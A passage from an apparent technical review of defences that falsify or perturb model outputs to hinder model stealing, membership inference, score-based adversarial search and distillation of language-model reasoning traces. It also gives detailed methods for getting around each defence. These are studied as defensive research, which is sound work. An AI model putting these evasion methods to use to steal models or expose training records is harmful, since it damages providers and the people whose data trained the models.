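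They also tested an attacker who generated graphs with the same structural statistics as ordinary ones. The MUTAG copy reached 61.5%, barely more than before. In another version of this test, the informed attacker's copy was 52.2% accurate, compared with 60.3% for an attacker who ignored the defence. The attack may therefore have been too weak to show how well GraphRP resists imitation.

### What false flags cost

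Suppose a provider flags 5% of ordinary queries and accuracy on them falls from 95% to 20%. Overall user accuracy is then

$$0.95 \times 95\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 91.25\%$$

Average accuracy falls by only 3.75 points, but the whole loss comes from the flagged queries, where accuracy falls by 75 points. If the provider flags accounts instead of single queries, a few customers may get wrong answers to four out of five questions for as long as they use the service.

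Attackers are also rare, so even a good detector mostly flags honest customers. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and the detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, it flags 90 of the 100 attackers and 999 of the 99,900 honest customers:

$$\frac{90}{90+999} \approx 8\%$$

More than nine out of ten flagged accounts are honest. Catching every attacker would raise the share of flagged accounts that belong to attackers to only 9%. Cutting the false flag rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 47%, and a rate of 0.01% would raise it to 90%. A provider that plans to send wrong labels or decoys to flagged accounts would therefore gain more by reducing false flags than by catching the last few attackers.

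Small error rates also add up when a provider checks the same customer repeatedly. In one test, Model-Guardian wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary batches of 50 queries. If those errors were independent, a customer who sent 500 batches would have a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by cutting off an account only if most of its queries look malicious.

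A milder response does less harm to users who are wrongly flagged, but it also protects the model less. Against the DFME attack, Model-Guardian's altered scores alone left the copied model at 53.5% accuracy, while D-ADD's random labels brought it down to 10.5% in Mei and colleagues' tests.

### Attackers who look like ordinary customers

The main objection to all these defences is that an attacker can send ordinary-looking queries. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MISLEADER* that this is increasingly realistic, because providers train large models on broad public data and attackers can collect similar data.

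Mei and colleagues assume the opposite. They say an attacker with enough images like the target's training data would not need to steal the model. Kariyappa and Qureshi make a similar point but specify that the images would have to be labelled. Labels are often the expensive part. A rival clinic may have thousands of photographs of moles but no dermatologist with time to diagnose them, and it could use the target model to label them.

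In a test of D-ADD, Mei and colleagues gave an attacker 5,000 genuine CIFAR10 images to mix with unrelated ones, at a ratio of one to nine, to try to make the account look ordinary. The attacker's copy of the model was 89.3% accurate without the defence and 25.9% accurate with it. The researchers count this as a success because a copy trained only on the 5,000 genuine images reached 70.8%, so the attacker gained nothing by adding the others. But the attacker could send only the genuine images, which the detector is designed to accept, and keep the 70.8% copy. With 500 genuine images, the same approach gave a copy that was 35.8% accurate.

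Mixing can work better if the attacker knows what proportion of genuine images will satisfy the detector. Suppose one in ten is enough. The attacker can follow each of its $H$ genuine images with nine unrelated ones, and if the provider examines the last $N$ queries, the number that escape detection is at most

$$H \times \min(N, 10)$$

An attacker with 500 genuine images can get all 5,000 queries through if the window is 64 queries long, but at most 2,000 if it is 4. A very short window makes the statistics less reliable, so shortening it to catch this attacker makes it harder to recognise honest customers.

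Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. Yang and colleagues admit that Model-Guardian can't resist this. An attacker with 20 million queries could divide them among slightly more than 400 accounts, and none would reach the 50,000 queries at which the provider decides whether to cut an account off. The reseller network that Anthropic described had more than 20,000 accounts. QUEEN has a similar weakness because it adds up coverage separately for each user, so a new account starts from zero.

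Splitting queries across accounts helps less against D-ADD, since a few dozen pictures of dogs and lorries look odd whichever account they come from. An attacker with 50,000 queries would need almost 800 accounts to keep each one below the detector's window of 64 queries. Splitting doesn't help at all against GraphRP or adaptive misinformation, which assess each query separately.

### Defending without looking for unusual queries

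Cheng and colleagues respond by giving up on detection. Their defence, MISLEADER, replaces the target with a new model $d$ that gives everyone the same kind of answer but is meant to be hard to copy. They train it with the objective

$$\min_d \max_{f_s}\ \Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_t(x), d(x)\big) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \tilde P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_s(x), d(x)\big)\Big]$$

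Here $f_t$ is the original target, $f_s$ is a simulated copy and $P$ is the ordinary data. The first term keeps the new model's answers close to the original's. In the second term, the simulated copy is trained to imitate the new model as closely as possible, while the new model is trained to make the remaining error as large as possible. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

The provider doesn't know which queries a real attacker will send, so it makes stand-ins ($\tilde P$) by cropping, flipping, distorting and recolouring its own training images. In each round of training, the simulated copy takes one or more steps towards imitating the defended model, and the defended model then takes a step that improves the whole objective. Cheng and colleagues repeat this with three network designs and return the average of the three models' answers. They had found that a copy was most accurate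 when it had the same design as the model it was copying, and no single design matches all three.

The table compares several defences against DFME on CIFAR10. The figures for adaptive misinformation and Model-Guardian come from Yang and colleagues' tests, and the others come from the papers that proposed each defence. The experimental settings varied, so small differences mean little.

| Defence | Copy accuracy without defence | Copy accuracy with defence | User accuracy without defence | User accuracy with defence |
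|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive misinformation | 88.1% | 82.0% | 95.5% | 94.6% |
| D-ADD | 91.1% | 10.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Model-Guardian | 88.1% | 11.8% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| MISLEADER | 87.4% | 40.7% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

D-ADD and Model-Guardian did much better than MISLEADER here because they detected the attacker. MISLEADER's advantage is that it doesn't need to track accounts and can't flag customers by mistake.

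An attacker can recover much of the lost accuracy by using only labels. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of a label-only attack, MISLEADER lowered the copy's accuracy from 84.7% to 71.0% on CIFAR10 and from 72.6% to 55.8% on CIFAR100. Another recent defence, DNF, did slightly better on CIFAR100, lowering the copy's accuracy to 53.0%.

With MISLEADER, user accuracy rose by about half a point on CIFAR10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% on CIFAR100. But this compares three models with one, and averaging several models usually improves accuracy by itself, so three models trained without the defence might have done better still. The provider also has to train all three against simulated copies and run all three for every query. Because everyone gets the new model's answers, any distortion of the probabilities affects every customer who uses those probabilities.

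Cheng and colleagues justify MISLEADER by arguing that attackers can send ordinary queries, but most of their detailed results come from attackers who generated artificial ones. They also tested Knockoff Nets attacks that used pictures similar to the target's training data, and report that MISLEADER beat the other defences by more than 5% in many cases.

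## Misleading attackers who seek training members or inputs that fool the model

Some attackers want to find out whether a certain person's record was in a model's training data, and others want to find an input that the model gets wrong. Both can do this without copying the model, usually by using the scores in its answers, so researchers have designed ways to alter the scores to mislead them.

### How scores reveal training records

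Membership inference relies on models being more confident about records they were trained on. The simplest method is to query the model with a record and guess that the record was in the training data if the highest probability in the output is above some threshold.

A more careful attacker first trains an imitation of the target, called a shadow model, on its own data. Because the attacker knows which records it used, it can collect the shadow model's scores for members and non-members and train a second classifier to tell them apart. It then gives this classifier the target's scores for the record. Researchers usually test such attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing is 50% accurate.

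### MemGuard

Small changes to the scores can fool an attack classifier, just as small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, turned this weakness into a defence. The provider doesn't know the attacker's classifier, so it trains one of its own, $g$, which takes the scores $s$ and returns the probability that the record is a member. For each query, the provider looks for the smallest change $r$ that leaves this classifier undecided:

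$$\min_r \|r\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(s+r)=\tfrac12, \quad \arg\max_j (s_j+r_j)=\arg\max_j s_j$$

The altered scores must also remain valid probabilities. The provider aims for one half because an attacker who knew that the scores always pointed to the wrong answer could reverse that answer.

The provider changes the logits and then converts them back into probabilities, so the output is always a valid set of probabilities. It adjusts the logits in small steps to reduce three penalties. The first applies when the classifier still leans toward "member" or "non-member", the second applies when the predicted label changes, and the third grows with the total change in the scores.

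The change it finds may exceed the perturbation budget ε, so the provider applies it only some of the time, with probability

$$p = \min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\|r\|_1},\,1\right)$$

Suppose a hospital's model returns (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for a patient in its training data, and $g$ is 0.9. The smallest change that lowers $g$ to 0.5 might give (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), with absolute changes that sum to 0.56. With a budget of 0.28, the provider would return the altered scores half the time, and $g$ would average 0.7. With a budget of 0.56 or more, it would always return them.

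To stop an attacker from repeating the query and comparing the answers, MemGuard bases the random choice on a rounded version of the input, so a repeated or slightly altered record gets the same choice.

Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on three datasets. On Location, which records the places people visited, the best attack was 81.1% accurate without a defence. With a budget of about 0.8, every attack they tried did no better than guessing, including one trained on scores that MemGuard had altered. On CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images from cancer patients, a budget of 0.3 was enough to reduce one attack to guessing, and 0.7 was enough for the rest.

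MemGuard reduced an attack on the Location dataset to guessing without changing any labels. Model stacking, an earlier defence that combines three classifiers trained on separate data, also reduced an attack on Location to guessing, but it changed 56.3% of the labels. However, MemGuard's distortion budget of 0.8 is large enough to lower a user's top score from 0.95 to 0.55.

### Attacks that use only labels

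An attacker can ignore the scores and check whether the label is right. If it answers "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly, its expected accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\text{accuracy on training data} - \text{accuracy on other data}}{2}$$

The models that Jia and colleagues defended were far more accurate on their training data than on other data. The last column of the table gives the formula's results for these models.

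| Dataset | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on other data | Best attack on undefended scores | Checking labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100.0% | 60.3% | 81.1% | 69.8% |
| Texas100 (hospital procedures) | 99.98% | 51.6% | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| CH-MNIST | 99.0% | 72.0% | 63.3% | 63.5% |

MemGuard does not change any labels, so this simple check works equally well with the defence on. An attack that was only 50% accurate on the defended Location model therefore did much worse than it could have. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) tested MemGuard with simple attacks, which were 69.1% accurate on the defended Location model and 74.2% accurate on another defended model.

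Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed how to get more than this from labels. A model's confidence in an input is related to how far the input lies from the decision boundary. For logistic regression the relationship is exact:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{\|\mathbf w\|}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $w = 1$, an input that gets a probability of 0.73 is about 1 unit from the boundary, and one that gets 0.88 is about 2 units away, so an attacker who can measure the distance doesn't need to see the probability. With neural networks the relationship is only approximate, but the attacker can add random noise to a record many times and count how often the label stays the same. If it stays the same most of the time, that suggests the record was in the training data.

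The researchers tested this attack against the strongest version of MemGuard, which could change the scores by any amount as long as the top label stayed the same.

| Dataset | Attack on true scores | Attack on scores altered by MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
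| Adult | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

The label-only attack used 10,000 queries per record, which would cost $1 at the price the researchers quote. A more efficient version for images needed about 2,500. MemGuard therefore makes an attack more expensive, but an attacker interested in one person can easily afford it. A provider might, however, notice thousands of near-identical queries.

Any defence that preserves accuracy by never changing a label has this weakness, because a label-only attack works exactly as well as before. A provider can truthfully say that users lose no accuracy, but not that the training records are private. Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest comparing every attack on the scores with the simple label check. If the attack on the scores does much worse, the defence has probably only hidden the information.

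Researchers found that a provider has to narrow the gap between the model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on other data, which means changing how it trains the model. Strong regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and differentially private training, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record, both worked but made the models less accurate. Starting from a model trained on public data considerably reduced the accuracy lost to private training.

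### Later tests of membership defences

Average attack accuracy can also understate the risk to the most vulnerable people. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five defences that offer no formal guarantee, using stronger attacks and focusing on the most vulnerable records. Earlier tests had underestimated the leakage by a factor of about ten. None of the five did as well as differentially private training tuned for accuracy, even though that tuning made its formal guarantee meaningless.

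Researchers still propose defences that alter scores. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) adjusts the noise to each query and warns that MemGuard may be less effective against attackers who adapt to its pattern. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) covers models that detect security flaws in software. Its defence sets the highest logit to zero and adds noise, but it chooses the label first, so a label-only attack should still work.

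*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) adds random noise to the logits, which can change the predicted label. This weakened the attack without retraining, but the amount of noise needed varied between models. The attack targets records near the decision boundary, where noise changes labels most easily, so users with borderline cases would be affected most.

### Watching the scores to find a fooling input

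An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can search like the spammer who reworded a message while watching the spam score. It makes small changes to a picture and keeps those that shrink the margin, the gap between the logit of the correct label $y$ and the highest other logit:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k\ne y} z_k(x)$$

Once the margin falls below zero, the model gives the wrong label. The attacker limits the total change so that a person would still see the same picture.

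This search takes few queries. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested the Square attack, which changes square patches of a picture at random positions. The attack reduced a CIFAR10 classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 39.4% with 100 queries per picture, and to 0.1% with 2,500.

### Adding random noise to the input

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) studies a defence that adds random noise to every input before the model processes it. Suppose one of the attacker's changes would reduce the margin by 0.1, but the noise shifts the margin in each answer by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the attacker compares one noisy answer with the change and one without it, about 44% of the time they will wrongly conclude that the change increases the margin.

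The noise works best when it is larger than the attacker's trial changes. An attacker can respond by making larger changes, although these also make the search less precise, or by repeating each query and averaging the answers. With a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, the Square attack failed on 30.1% of CIFAR10 pictures when it queried each trial once, but on only 12.1% when it averaged ten answers per trial. Another attack, NES, failed slightly more often on ImageNet when it averaged, because the repeats left fewer queries for the search.

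In the main comparison, Qin and colleagues chose the step size and number of repeats that suited each attack best. The noise lowered user accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. The Square attack still succeeded on 88% of CIFAR10 pictures and 90% of ImageNet pictures. Fine-tuning the CIFAR10 model on noisy pictures let the researchers use more noise, which cut the attack's success rate to 62% and left user accuracy at 92.4%.

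Byun, Go and Kim (2021) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that even a little noise could stop most such attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues say this overestimates how well small noise works because it ignores attackers who make larger trial changes. In their own tests, NES almost never failed when its trial changes were as large as the noise.

### Sending the search in the wrong direction

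Chen and colleagues leave the input alone and change the scores so that progress looks like failure. Their defence, AAA, divides the possible margins into intervals of width $\tau$ and reverses the trend within each one. If $a$ is the middle of the interval that contains the true margin $m$, the provider aims to return

$$\tilde m = a - \alpha(m-a) \qquad a = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{m}{\tau}\right\rfloor + \frac12\right)\tau$$

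With their settings of $\tau = 6$ and $\alpha = 1$, a true margin of 5 is returned as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. An attacker who has reduced the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the returned margin rise and discards the change. The returned margin never falls below zero, so the label stays the same.

The provider also adjusts the scores so that the top probability is close to a calibrated one, which limits how far it can change the margin. With ten labels and a top probability of 0.9, the margin can be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.4, depending on how the remaining 0.1 is divided. The provider can therefore mislead the attacker by changing the lower probabilities, but users who rely on the second or third label get less accurate information. With only two labels, the top probability fixes the margin, so the provider can't mislead the attacker this way.

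The table compares the two defences in Chen and colleagues' tests. The last two columns give the accuracy that remained after a Square attack.

| Model and defence | User accuracy | Calibration error | After 100 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, none | 94.8% | 3.5% | 39.4% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR10, random noise | 91.1% | 6.3% | 60.8% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR10, AAA | 94.8% | 2.5% | 81.4% | 80.6% |
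| ImageNet, none | 77.1% | 5.4% | 52.3% | 9.3% |
| ImageNet, random noise | 75.3% | 5.8% | 58.7% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, AAA | 77.2% | 4.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |

After 2,500 queries, the attack had fooled the model with random noise on about 46% of the CIFAR10 pictures it normally got right, compared with 15% for AAA. Random noise looks better here than in Qin and colleagues' own tests, where the attacker had up to 10,000 queries, could change each pixel more and tuned its method to the defence. AAA's calibration error is lower than the undefended model's partly because that model had no calibration step, which a provider could add without AAA.

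An attacker who suspects AAA can reverse the attack by keeping the changes that seem to set it back. On CIFAR10, this reversed attack lowered the model's accuracy after 100 queries to 57.3%, compared with 81.4% under the ordinary attack. Chen and colleagues then developed AAA-sine, a smoother version in which the returned margin rises in some places and falls in others. Its accuracy was 78.3% under the ordinary attack and 76.4% under the reversed one.

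Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, found a simple way around this version too. Their attacker tries to lower the margin until progress stops, then tries to raise it, and keeps switching between the two. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

### Defences proposed in 2026

Fu and colleagues propose breaking the curve into many short pieces, so that neighbouring margins can give very different answers. If $b$ is the bottom of the interval, the provider returns one of two values:

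$$b + h\tau + (1-h)(m-b) \qquad\text{or}\qquad b + h\tau - h(m-b)$$

The choice depends on which narrow band the margin falls in. With $\tau = 8$, $h = 0.3$ and bands one tenth of an interval wide, true margins of 5, 4.5 and 3.5 become 0.9, 5.55 and 1.35. The attacker can't tell from these numbers that it is steadily getting closer.

Fu and colleagues report that this beats both AAA and random noise on ImageNet, even against the strongest adaptive attacks they tried. But an attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can recover the original margin $m$. Within an interval, the first expression always gives a value above $b + h\tau$ and the second a value below it, so the attacker can tell which one the provider used and solve for $m$. For example, a returned margin of 0.9 can only come from $m = 5$. The defence therefore depends on keeping these settings secret from someone who can send thousands of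 queries and look for the jumps.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies all the logits by a positive factor, which keeps the labels in order but falsifies the gaps between their logits. Multiplying the mole's logits by 0.5 raises its probability of melanoma from 0.10 to 0.19, and multiplying them by 3 lowers it to 0.003. The clinic that refers patients above 0.05 would refer this one in the first case but not in the second. An attacker could get around this by tracking the ratio of two gaps, such as $(z_1-z_2)/(z_1-z_3)$, which scaling doesn't change.

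Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, calculate the change for each query. If $f$ is the gap between the top two true probabilities and $\tilde f$ is the gap the attacker sees, the provider solves

$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x)\big\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat y - \tilde y\|_1 \le \xi$$

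while keeping the top label. Here $\hat y$ is the true answer, $\tilde y$ is the returned one and $\xi$ is the budget. A negative result means that a change to the picture that appears to help the attacker tends to do the opposite. The answer contains no randomness, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

Javeri and colleagues tested the defence against four attacks on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. They report that it protects better than earlier methods, with no loss of accuracy. So far, the evidence for these newer defences comes from the researchers who proposed them, and AAA-sine also looked strong until other researchers attacked it.

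None of the label-preserving defences stops an attacker who searches using only labels. Chen and colleagues consider this a smaller threat because such attacks need thousands of queries instead of dozens. They also say AAA doesn't stop attackers who find an input that fools another model and send it to the target.

### When one change can serve several aims

Altering the scores while keeping the label can hinder all three kinds of attacker, but all three can fall back on labels. The provider gains by forcing them to send more queries to do so. The increase may be small for someone copying a model with few categories. An attacker testing one person's record may need thousands of queries instead of one, but these still cost little.

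Output changes that mislead one attacker can fail to stop another. AAA keeps the top probability close to its calibrated value, so a membership attacker can still look for unusually high confidence. MemGuard has to disguise that confidence, which makes the scores less useful to customers who need to know how much to trust an answer.

MemGuard's protection against repeated queries can also help an attacker searching for an input that fools the model. Similar inputs share the same random choice, so if the provider leaves one picture's scores unaltered, it may also return true scores for the small variations the attacker tries next.

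Training a model to tolerate input noise could create a more serious conflict. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that training on shifted copies of each picture raised a model's accuracy on new pictures from 49.7% to 58.7%, but made it easier for attackers to identify training members by querying shifted copies. Fine-tuning on noisy pictures, as Qin and colleagues did to strengthen their defence, might expose training records in the same way.

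## Altering the text and reasoning of language models

A provider can change a classifier's scores without changing the label. But a language model usually returns only text, so the attacker trains on the same words that the user reads.

The attacker's copy learns by trying to predict each token of the target's answer from the tokens before it. If $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the tokens and $q$ is the probability the copy gives to the correct next one, training reduces

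$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \log q(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

When an attacker trains a model on another model's outputs, every token counts equally, whether it belongs to the final answer, a calculation or a remark such as "Wait, let me check". Users read more selectively. Those who want only the answer may skip the reasoning trace, and those who read it can follow the same step in many different wordings. The defences below therefore change the trace and try to keep the final answer correct. They help only providers that show full traces, and many now show summaries instead.

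Small faults also add up in text. If each token had a 1% chance of being out of place, a trace of 1,000 tokens would contain ten misplaced tokens on average, and only about one trace in 23,000 would have none. In practice it can be worse, because the model generates each word based on the ones before it, so one strange word can lead to more.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the target picks each token. Like the designers of prediction poisoning, they use a stand-in for the attacker's copy. The provider chooses a loss $\ell(\theta)$ that measures how badly the stand-in, with parameters $\theta$, does on a set of reasoning problems. If the stand-in took one small training step of size $\eta$ on a candidate token $k$, its parameters would become

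$$\theta_k^{+} = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log q(k\mid x;\theta)$$

and its loss on the problems would change by

$$\Delta_k = \ell(\theta_k^{+}) - \ell(\theta)$$

A positive $\Delta_k$ means that learning to write this token would make the stand-in worse at the problems. The provider adds this score, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the target's own log-probabilities before sampling:

$$\tilde p(k\mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p(k\mid x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta_k\right)$$

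Here $p$ is the target's probability and $\tau$ is the temperature.

Calculating $\Delta_k$ directly would take a training step and a full set of test problems for every token in the vocabulary, each time the target writes a word. Savani and colleagues avoid this with calculus. When $\eta$ is very small,

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\eta} \approx \big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \log q(k\mid x;\theta)\big\rangle$$

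The same product also gives the rate at which token $k$ becomes more likely as the stand-in's parameters move along $\nabla\ell$, the direction that makes the stand-in worse. The provider can therefore save one slightly worsened version of the stand-in in advance and compare the two versions for each new token:

$$\hat\Delta_k = \frac{\log q(k\mid x;\theta + h\nabla\ell) - \log q(k\mid x;\theta)}{h}$$

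The distance $h$ was 0.0001 in the experiments. Two runs of the stand-in give the score for every token at once. ADS-C, the classifier defence, uses nearly the same comparison for labels.

Suppose the target has just written "half of 100 is" and gives probabilities of 0.70 to "50", 0.25 to "fifty" and 0.05 to "about". The stand-in gives these words 0.600, 0.300 and 0.100, and the worsened version, with $h = 0.01$, gives them 0.594, 0.303 and 0.103. The scores are about −1, 1 and 3. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a temperature of 1, the target's probabilities become 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. With $\lambda = 1$ they become 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, so the most likely word is now "about", which the target would originally have chosen 5% of the time.

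Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The provider's stand-in for the attacker's copy was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, but the copy was a Llama model of the same size, so the provider had guessed its design wrongly. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The baseline was raising the temperature, which also makes traces worse to learn from. In one test, raising the temperature left the copy worse than it was before training only once the defended model's accuracy had fallen to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the defended model was still 70% accurate when the copy reached that point.

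Dao and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test three times at four strengths, with the same three models. The table shows the fluency of the traces, which a language model scored from 1 to 100. The copy answered 43.5% of the questions correctly before it received any traces.

| Sampling method | Target accuracy | Copy accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, temperature 0.9 | 89.4% | 57.5% | 97.3 |
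| Antidistillation, λ = 0.0158 | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96.4 |
| Antidistillation, λ = 0.0237 | 84.5% | 56.3% | 88.5 |
| Antidistillation, λ = 0.0316 | 79.1% | 50.8% | 64.5 |
| Antidistillation, λ = 0.0395 | 66.3% | 40.4% | 36.6 |
| Ordinary, temperature 1.5 | 59.8% | 56.1% | 37.4 |

The weakest setting gave no protection. At each of the other three, the target lost more points than the copy did. By the standard that Ullah and Khojasteh applied to classifiers, a provider would do no worse by selling a less accurate model. The defence looks better when measured by how much the attacker gained from copying. Ordinary traces raised the copy's accuracy by 14 points, while traces at the third strength raised it by about 7. Only the strongest setting left the copy less accurate than it started, and at that setting a third of the target's answers were wrong.

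The defence had even less effect on MATH, where the copy was 14.1% accurate after training on ordinary traces and 13.1% to 14.0% accurate with antidistillation sampling. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the strongest setting lowered the scores of both the target and the copy by about 8 points.

A provider can't take a value of $\lambda$ from a paper and use it on another system. Savani and colleagues' published examples use values below 0.007, while others have needed values above 0.08 to get a strong effect with the same target model.

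### Faults that a reader can see

Savani and colleagues printed some of the altered traces. At a setting where the target was 82.0% accurate, it solved a problem about a girl saving for a wallet almost normally, but then called her "Stingy Betty" and put the stray word "beverage" before a sentence. At 70.8% accuracy, the target responded to a problem about a painter's sales by repeating the word "fiber" over and over, then stated that the model was not designed to help with painting charges, and then solved the problem correctly. At 28.4%, it responded to a question about beetles with remarks about rodents and alcohol, long runs of Chinese characters and the name Raymond five times in a row, before giving the correct answer of 1,080.

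Ordinary sampling at high temperatures causes faults too, and it also produced a garbled trace at a similar accuracy to the beetle example. But antidistillation sampling tends to fall into loops. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 2,470 MATH problems. At the strength tested, 59.5% of the altered traces were degenerate, compared with 1.0% of undefended traces. A trace counted as degenerate if one token repeated at least ten times in a row or if more than half of its four-token sequences were repeats. The altered traces were 17% longer than normal, but 41% of their tokens were repetition.

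These loops expose a weakness in how researchers measure user accuracy. Many traces reach the length limit before the model has finished, so Savani and colleagues append a line that begins the final answer and let the model complete it. Later studies copied this method, which can credit the target with an answer that a user would never have received. In Hartman and colleagues' test, 87.7% of the altered traces reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, so at most 12.3% finished, yet 36.3% counted as correct. At least 66% of the correct answers therefore came from unfinished traces. The limit was tight, since half of the undefended traces also reached it, but a user whose answer ends in a loop is unlikely to count it as correct.

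### Training the target to write text that copies badly

Antidistillation sampling has to run the stand-in for every token, which slows the service down. A provider can instead train the change into the target. Li and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name Defensive Output Generation, or DOGe. As Hartman and colleagues describe it, the aim is to find target parameters $\theta_T$ that solve

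$$\max_{\theta_T}\ \big[\text{Perf}(\theta_T) - \lambda\,\text{Perf}(\theta_S^*)\big]$$

where Perf is performance on the tasks and $\theta_S^*$ is the best copy that an attacker could train on the target's outputs. DOGe retrains only the target's last layer, which turns its internal values into token scores. The training rewards correct answers and also rewards token probabilities that differ as much as possible from a stand-in's.

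Once trained, the target needs no extra computation, but the provider can't adjust the strength of the defence without training it again. The text also gets worse. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model score 150 traces for coherence, naturalness and readability. The average was 4.01 out of 5 for the original traces, 2.71 for antidistillation sampling and 2.40 for DOGe, which soon began to repeat whole phrases. Both defences also made the target less accurate. Hartman and colleagues left DOGe out of their comparison because retraining a model on a few sets of problems can make it forget other skills, but they did not test whether this happened to DOGe.

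Conflict-aware logit adapters, the defence by Dao and colleagues, leave the target's parameters as they are and add a small trained component, the adapter $A$. It reads the target's last internal values $h_t$ and adjusts the token scores $\tilde z_t$:

$$z_t = \tilde z_t + \delta\,A(h_t)$$

The provider can set the strength $\delta$ anywhere from 0 to 1 while the service is running.

The researchers trained the adapter on 6,800 mathematics problems, using the target's own answers. In each round, a stand-in with 1.5 billion parameters takes a temporary step that makes it slightly worse at predicting those answers. The adapter then learns to move the target's probabilities towards the ones this worsened stand-in gives, $u_t^+$:

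$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\text{KL}\big(u_t^{+}\,\|\,q_t\big)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $q_t$ is the defended target's distribution and KL measures how much two distributions differ. The weight $w_t$ is larger where the stand-in's next-token prediction is less certain. The comparison covers only the stand-in's 50 most likely tokens, which should keep nonsense words out. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}}$, keeps the probabilities close to the original target's final predictions and to the predictions of one of its middle layers, which Dao and colleagues expected to favour fluent wording.

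The two losses often pull the adapter in different directions. If $g_u$ is the gradient of the loss that protects users and $g_a$ is the gradient of the loss that harms the copy, the adapter follows $g_u + \lambda g_a$, with

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \kappa - \frac{\langle g_u, g_a\rangle}{\|g_a\|^2}\right)$$

The rule makes the smallest correction that guarantees some progress against the copy. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.5, as in the experiments, and $g_u$ is (1, 0). If $g_a$ is (0.6, 0.8), the gradients already agree enough, so $\lambda$ is 0 and the adapter follows $g_u$ alone. If $g_a$ is (−0.6, 0.8), the gradients conflict, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.1 and the adapter follows (0.34, 0.88).

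On GSM8K, averaged over three runs, the results were as follows.

| Adapter strength δ | Target accuracy | Copy accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89.4% | 56.1% | 97.5 |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 52.2% | 94.1 |
| 0.80 | 79.9% | 47.7% | 87.5 |
| 0.85 | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79.3 |

The text stays far more fluent than under antidistillation sampling, especially at the stronger settings, but the protection is only slightly better. A batch of prompts took 31.5 seconds, about a fifth longer than without a defence. At a strength of 0.80, the target and the copy each lost 9 to 10 points compared with ordinary sampling, and the copy still gained about 4 points from training on the traces. At 0.25, the copy lost 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs.

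Dao and colleagues describe the defence as particularly effective on MATH when the target keeps its accuracy. At the weakest setting, the copy scored 13.5%, compared with 14.1% after ordinary sampling. On MMLU, ordinary traces raised the copy's accuracy from 25.6% to 51.2%, and it still reached 47.0% under the strongest adapter setting.

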